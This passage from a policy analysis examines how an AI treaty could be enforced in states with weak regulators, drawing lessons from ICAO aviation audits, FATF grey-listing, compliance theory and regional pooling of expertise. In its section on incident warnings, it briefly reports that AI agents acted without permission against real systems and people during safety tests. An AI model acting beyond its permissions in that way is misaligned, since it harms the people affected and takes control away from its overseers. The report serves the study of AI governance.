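In Africa, surveillance improved almost as much as the laws did, but the score for acting on problems rose by only half as much. The region now has better aviation laws than the world average but far weaker enforcement.

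Countries can also lose capacity. Where ICAO had audited a country more than once, the score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. Nigeria's score rose from 70 percent in 2023 to 91 percent after an ICAO visit in April 2026, the trade site Logistafrica reported. But Nigeria's data protection commission gave up nearly all its orders against Meta, so an AI treaty that rated whole countries as strong or weak would hide large differences between agencies in the same government.

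ICAO can't ground an airline, but a country can refuse to let a foreign airline fly there. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates each country's aviation authority. If the authority falls short of ICAO standards, the country's airlines may keep their existing US flights but can't add new ones. Mexico's airlines were under this restriction from May 2021 to September 2023, while US airlines could still add flights on the same routes. The EU can ban a single airline or every airline that a country oversees.

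These restrictions give a government a commercial reason to pay for inspectors, but only if its country has airlines that want to fly to the United States or Europe. They also protect domestic passengers less, because an airline banned from Europe may still fly within its own country.

Fatal accidents have fallen since the audits began, even as traffic has grown. ICAO partly credits the audits, along with better technology and other safety measures. It compares actual accidents with a projection based on the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the audits, because better aircraft alone would have brought accidents below the projection.

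### The money-laundering lists

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It sets standards for fighting money laundering and terrorist financing. More than 200 jurisdictions have agreed to follow these standards, though FATF had only 39 members in 2022. Teams of experts review a country's laws and then visit to judge whether the laws work. If they find serious weaknesses, FATF and the country agree on a plan to fix them by set deadlines, and FATF puts the country on its "grey list". FATF can put a country that fails to cooperate on its "black list".

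FATF's black list has three countries. According to FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FATF asks other countries to cut banking ties with North Korea, apply countermeasures to Iran and check transactions with Myanmar more closely. It asks for none of these measures against grey-listed countries and advises banks not to cut off whole classes of customers there. In October 2026, FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list and warned Vietnam about its slow progress. Going by FATF's June list (2026), 18 countries remain on the grey list, including Kenya.

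If FATF demands so little against grey-listed countries, why do they fear the list? Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks and investors do the enforcing, because they treat a listing as a warning and move their money elsewhere. Researchers disagree about how much money moves:

- Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, found a large effect. Global Finance gives the fund's estimate as a fall in capital inflows of about 7.6 percent of GDP.
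- Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, put the fall in banking and capital inflows at 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP.
- Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned the market explanation. In later work they found no significant link between listing and any of four kinds of financial flow, including foreign investment and World Bank aid.

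Lagarda and Verastegui's method is better for detecting a sudden effect, because they look for a jump at the moment FATF publishes a decision, and annual data can hide such a jump. But Case-Ruchala and Nance plausibly argue that the effect should be small because banks already buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients, which are more informative than a country's place on a list. They think governments obey partly because everyone believes the list does damage.

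Lagarda and Verastegui found that the drop in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. By their estimate, a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion would receive $325 million to $650 million less in a quarter. After a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss, probably because foreign banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

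The rush to leave the list can also hurt people who have no bank account. *FATF Greylisting and Financial Inclusion*, a paper from the British security think tank RUSI, uses Nigeria as its main case. It argues that governments and banks under pressure become too cautious, which raises compliance costs and leads banks to turn away customers who lack the right documents. The evidence is mostly interviews, since nobody has consistently measured access to finance before and after a listing.

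The pressure has mostly produced legislation. FATF (2022) reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent in 2012, but only 10 percent had effective supervision. While 52 percent had adequate laws for revealing who really owns a company, 9 percent applied them effectively. FATF itself complained of a "tick box" approach, and the headline of the Basel Institute on Governance's *Global fight against money laundering* (2024) described "progress on paper". Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) collected estimates that authorities seize perhaps 0.1 to 1.1 percent of illicit money, although such figures leave out crimes that the rules deterred.

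### Unable or unwilling?

Whether to help or punish a treaty's weak members depends on why they break it. In "On Compliance" (1993), the American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments usually mean to keep the treaties they sign, and that they fail mostly because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to comply, or the required changes take time. Sanctions do little about these causes, so Chayes and Chayes preferred clearer rules, technical help and regular reviews.

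The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that good compliance may only mean that a treaty requires little. They call a treaty deep if it makes governments act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a government can gain by cheating, and the stronger the punishment has to be.

Suppose two countries agree to limit AI training, and each gains 2 units a year from the other's restraint. If one cheats, the other retaliates by dropping the limit. A country that would gain 1 unit by cheating has little reason to, because half a year of retaliation would wipe out the gain. If cheating would bring 6 units, perhaps because the winner would dominate a new industry, retaliation would have to last more than three years to outweigh the gain.

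The aviation scores mostly support Chayes and Chayes, since many countries improved after auditors told them exactly what was wrong. The FATF results give some support to the other side, since countries passed laws quickly once a listing threatened their banks. But the threat did much less to make supervision effective, either because governments did the minimum or because training bank inspectors takes time even under pressure.

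An AI treaty would probably have some members that lack the capacity to comply and others that are hard to punish. If Vietnam's AI authority failed to pass on an incident report, a lack of staff would be a likely cause, and a sanction would take away money it needed. If the United States or China broke a limit on training frontier models, it could not credibly blame a lack of capacity. But each is the country best placed to punish the other, and most other countries depend on their models and chips.

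### Which AI risks depend on the weakest country?

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished weakest-link goods from best-shot goods. If each landowner on a low island builds a section of the sea wall, the wall is a weakest-link good, because the lowest section determines whether everyone floods. A vaccine is closer to a best-shot good, because one successful laboratory can supply the world.

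If a ban had to hold in 190 countries, and each had a 99 percent chance of enforcing it, the chance that all would succeed would be 0.99^190, or about 15 percent. By contrast, if only one of three evaluators had to find a flaw in a model, and each had a 70 percent chance of finding it, the chance of success would be 1 − 0.3^3, or about 97 percent. Both calculations assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. In practice, evaluators who use the same tests may miss the same flaw.

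AI risks fall at different points between these two kinds:

| Risk | Whose enforcement matters most | Effect of a weak country |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe training of a frontier model | The home states of developers, and countries with very large data centres | Small unless it hosts enough chips |
| Misuse of a model on the developer's servers | The developer and its home state, which can have requests refused and accounts closed | Moderate, since local police may not pursue the user |
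| Misuse of an open-weight model | The developer's home state before release, and every country afterwards | Large, since an attacker can work from there |
| A flaw that appears everywhere | A few capable evaluators | Small |
| A flaw in one language or local service | The country where people use it | Large for its own residents, and for others if it is an early warning |

The first row could change as training gets cheaper. More countries will be able to host a dangerous run, so a limit on such runs will depend on many more governments than it does now. A few governments can still handle the testing of frontier models, provided they share the results.

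### Protection borrowed from other countries' rules

Countries that can't enforce their own rules on developers may still benefit from European or American ones. Christoph and Iradukunda disagree about how much these countries gain from EU rules. Christoph's doubts rest on a comparison with data protection, which Schwab and colleagues summarise. To obey the EU's data protection law, companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for everyone else. AI rules that only require documents don't give companies the same reason to extend protections outside the EU. Christoph comes close to Iradukunda's view on frontier models, where EU rules might force changes to the model itself if the EU specifies them early enough.

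Even the data protection precedent is weaker than it looks. Meta offered privacy tools globally, but a Lagos court found that it still profiled Nigerian users unlawfully. A country that relies on European rules gets only the protections that are cheaper for a company to provide everywhere than just in Europe, and would need its own law for the rest.

A home state can act much faster than Brussels. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced Claude models, which returned on 1 July. In October the legal affairs publication Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system ("The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System"). No state with little regulatory capacity could have removed a frontier model from the market that quickly.

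The episode is much weaker evidence that the United States will protect people elsewhere. Other governments had no vote on whether the models should be withdrawn or restored. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. A health ministry abroad therefore couldn't tell whether the models that returned in July were safer for its patients, or whether anyone had considered those patients.

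### Leicht's case for governing deployment

Schwab and colleagues set out Anton Leicht's argument that countries without a frontier developer should stop trying to constrain countries that have one. The EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically risky. The US government treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity and won't let a treaty bind it. Earlier European technology rules spread partly because few politicians outside Europe paid attention, but more of them now pay attention to AI. Leicht concludes that countries without a frontier developer can achieve more by governing how people use models.

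Much of the evidence supports him. Kenya's small data office fined a digital lender, and Indonesia and Malaysia held X responsible for Grok without having any power over how xAI trained it. Hacker and colleagues add that businesses that use AI have reasons to support rules for developers, because they want safer products and someone to share the liability.

But rules on use come too late for some dangers. Schwab and colleagues point out that whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends largely on its training data and safety training. If it can, people can produce them wherever the model is available. A hospital can follow every local rule and still be unable to remove a hidden flaw from a model it rents. Leicht advises weak regulators on where to spend any additional money, but following that advice would leave oversight of frontier training to home states whose priorities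 may differ.

Hacker and colleagues suggest that users' countries could still influence developers through technical standards. Most standards bodies give each country one vote, and in the EU a company that follows the approved standards is presumed to comply with the AI Act. A bloc of small countries could therefore shape a rule that the EU enforces. But they would have to send engineers to years of meetings, and companies can afford to send more.

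### Will developers move to lenient countries?

Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries with light rules, and an AI developer might do something similar. Training runs are the easiest thing to move, because a company can rent chips abroad. Moving the whole company is harder, because it would have to persuade researchers and investors to follow and might still need an American licence for its chips.

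So far, lax rules alone have not attracted a frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues found no binding text on general-purpose AI in seven jurisdictions, and no frontier developer is based in any of them. This is only slightly reassuring, because developers have had few strict rules to escape. An international ban on some kinds of training would give them a much stronger reason to leave.

Countries responded to lenient ship registries by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports. A government with a large market can do the same with AI by applying its rules to every model sold there, as the EU does. This doesn't work against a developer that doesn't need European customers, or against anyone who releases an open-weight model anonymously.

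### Warnings that never arrive

People who think weak members matter little can point to what a few capable testers have found without the help of reporting offices in places like Nairobi or Hanoi. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents that had acted without permission against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

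But those testers were looking for dangerous capabilities. Orembo argues that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm in a place whose languages and institutions the testers never considered. A UN scientific panel likewise found AI systems least predictable in places with few resources, where there is also the least reporting.

Rich countries would still miss some of the warnings even if poor countries reported incidents better. Neither California's rules nor the EU's combine related small incidents or require reports of near misses, according to a comparison by Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, 55 percent more than the year before, though some of that increase may come from more use or more press coverage.

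### A club of capable states

If most countries can't enforce an AI agreement, the few that can might make one among themselves. FATF, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, shows that a small group's rules can spread far beyond its members. A small group could also agree faster and share secret test results with less risk of a leak.

A club such as FATF gives outsiders little say in its rules and little reason to do more than appear to follow them. An AI club that published a grey list might repeat FATF's experience. Cloud companies could withdraw from listed countries, depriving hospitals and schools of AI services, while governments might rush to pass laws they could not enforce. ICAO's approach would work better for most members of an AI regime, because ICAO gives each country detailed findings on what to fix.

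Even a club of countries needs the two that matter most. Chatham House, a British think tank cited by Schwab and colleagues, argues that real coordination is impossible while private companies hold the data on what models can do and the great powers refuse binding commitments. It expects this to change only after a cross-border AI crisis. African countries were left out of the negotiations for the existing treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, though eleven countries from outside the Council took part. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council's AI committee only in 2025, after the text was finished.

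### What thin-capacity states can get from the UN and the AI institutes

The UN offers these countries a voice and some shared evidence. Eight of the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI are African, according to *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026). Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026. Orembo reports that a Pakistani delegate there objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. But the UN has no inspectors to send, and Tombe and Kilungu found that it had not yet created any mechanism for the technology and knowledge sharing its members had called for.

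Kenya takes part in the international network of AI evaluation institutes, which gives its officials contact with people who test frontier models. Membership does not give Kenya the right to test these models, because even the leading institutes depend on voluntary agreements with developers. Kenya also needs people who can evaluate imported models and write tests in Kenyan languages.

African countries could share those people in the African Union institute that Orembo proposes, as their medicines regulators already share assessors. Hacker and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that Britain had earmarked 116 million euros for its AI institute. If Africa's 54 countries split that sum equally, each would contribute about 2.1 million euros, well under half of what Kenya's data protection office spends in a year.

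Aviation has tried such pooling. Countries can hand some of their safety work to a regional body, such as the East African Community's oversight agency, which ICAO assessed in October 2024. The assessment is voluntary and produces a score that governments can use to judge how far to trust the body with particular tasks, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). Each country remains responsible for safety and needs enough staff to understand the regional body's reports. Members of an African AI institute would have the same duty. The institute could show that a lending model discriminates, but a national regulator would have to order the bank to stop using it.

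A shared institute may also be more independent of any one government. Tombe and Kilungu accuse the Kenyan state of using AI-generated content to promote its tax bill during the 2024 protests, when it also shut down the internet. A national AI office that answers to the president would struggle to investigate such misuse. A regional one could at least publish its findings if its founding treaty let it do so without the government's consent.
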